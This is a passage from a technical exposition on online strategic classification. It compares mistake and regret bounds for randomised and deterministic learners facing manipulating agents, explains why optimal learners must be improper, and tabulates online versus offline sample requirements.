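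With the constant of 8, the last bound is about 2,100 mistakes, or 21% of the 10,000 agents. This guarantee is still weak, but it improves quickly as the number of agents grows. The next table compares it with the bound for the deterministic biased weighted vote for k = 10, when the best of 1,000 classifiers errs on 1% of agents. Both columns show upper bounds on the number of mistakes, with constants included. For the randomised learner, the bound applies to the average over its random draws.

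| Agents | Biased weighted vote | Randomised learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 552 | 675 |
| 10,000 | 3,487 | 2,203 |
| 100,000 | 32,845 | 7,649 |
| 1,000,000 | 326,419 | 31,026 |

After a million agents, the randomised learner is guaranteed to have misclassified at most 3.1% of them, while the deterministic learner's guarantee remains at 33%. The randomised learner's guarantee would be the same if k were a million.

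A lender could not use this method as it stands, because the learner needs the true label of every agent it rejects. A lender could use the two 2023 algorithms that sometimes accept everyone, because they need labels only from the rounds in which they do so, but their regret is higher.

### Why the learner must be improper

The rule that accepts everyone is usually not in H, so the algorithm is improper. Hutton and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to H cannot always achieve the optimal rate. Their proof joins two problems that have no connection with each other. One is the guessing game with n targets, where a proper learner cannot look at the starting points by accepting them, and makes on the order of n mistakes. The other has no manipulation at all, and its labels are so noisy that every learner has a regret of order √(T log n). The adversary plays whichever is worse for the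 learner. For runs longer than n rounds, the regret of a proper learner is therefore at least of order

√(T log|H|) + |H|.

The second term is larger when T is below |H|²/log|H|, which is about 145,000 agents for 1,000 classifiers. With 10,000 agents, the two terms sum to about 1,263, ignoring constants, compared with 263 for the improper learner. A proper algorithm that learns only from rejected agents comes within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound. The improper learner uses only one rule from outside the class, the rule that accepts everyone, so if H contains that rule, restricting the learner to H does not worsen the bound.

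### Rounds and samples compared

None of these papers sets the new online rates beside the offline ones, but the comparison follows directly from their bounds. Online, the average regret per round falls below ε once 8√(ln|H|/T) is below ε, which means after

T = 64 ln|H|/ε² rounds.

An offline learner that publishes the classifier with the fewest strategic errors on its sample needs at most 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² samples, by the standard bound for finite classes. For 1,000 classifiers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 2,100 samples offline and 44,000 rounds online. Both grow like log|H|/ε², with different constants, and neither depends on k. In the agnostic case with a finite class, manipulation therefore no longer separates the two settings, provided that the online learner may randomise and agents see which classifier it draws.

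The online learner also works offline at this rate. If the agents come from one distribution, the learner can run the online algorithm on them and then pick at random one of the T classifiers it published. The algorithm fixed each classifier before the next agent arrived, so the classifier's strategic loss on that agent is an unbiased estimate of its error rate. On average, the chosen classifier's error rate is within ε of the best in H.

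In the realizable case, however, where a perfect classifier exists, the number of samples needed offline falls from the order of log|H|/ε² to log|H|/ε. Online, any learner makes at least on the order of min{|H|, √T} mistakes in the guessing game, so its average error cannot fall below ε until T is of order min{1/ε², |H|/ε}. The table gives the worst case over all graphs for 1,000 classifiers and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and δ.

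| | Samples offline | Rounds online, randomised learner |
|---|---|---|
| Some classifier is perfect | 691 | between 10,000 and 69,000 |
| No classifier need be perfect | 69,000 | 69,000 |

Without manipulation, halving would also need only about 691 rounds online, up to a constant. With manipulation, having a perfect classifier in H reduces the number of rounds online by at most a factor of log|H| here, while offline it reduces the sample size by a factor of 100. The online reduction is larger only when ε is below about 1/|H|, because the learner then has enough rounds to try every classifier once.

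The agnostic rates have not been shown to agree for infinite classes. The regret bound of Hutton and colleagues covers only finite classes. The 2024 bound of Ahmadi and colleagues covers infinite classes, but it applies to deterministic learners and still multiplies OPT by k.
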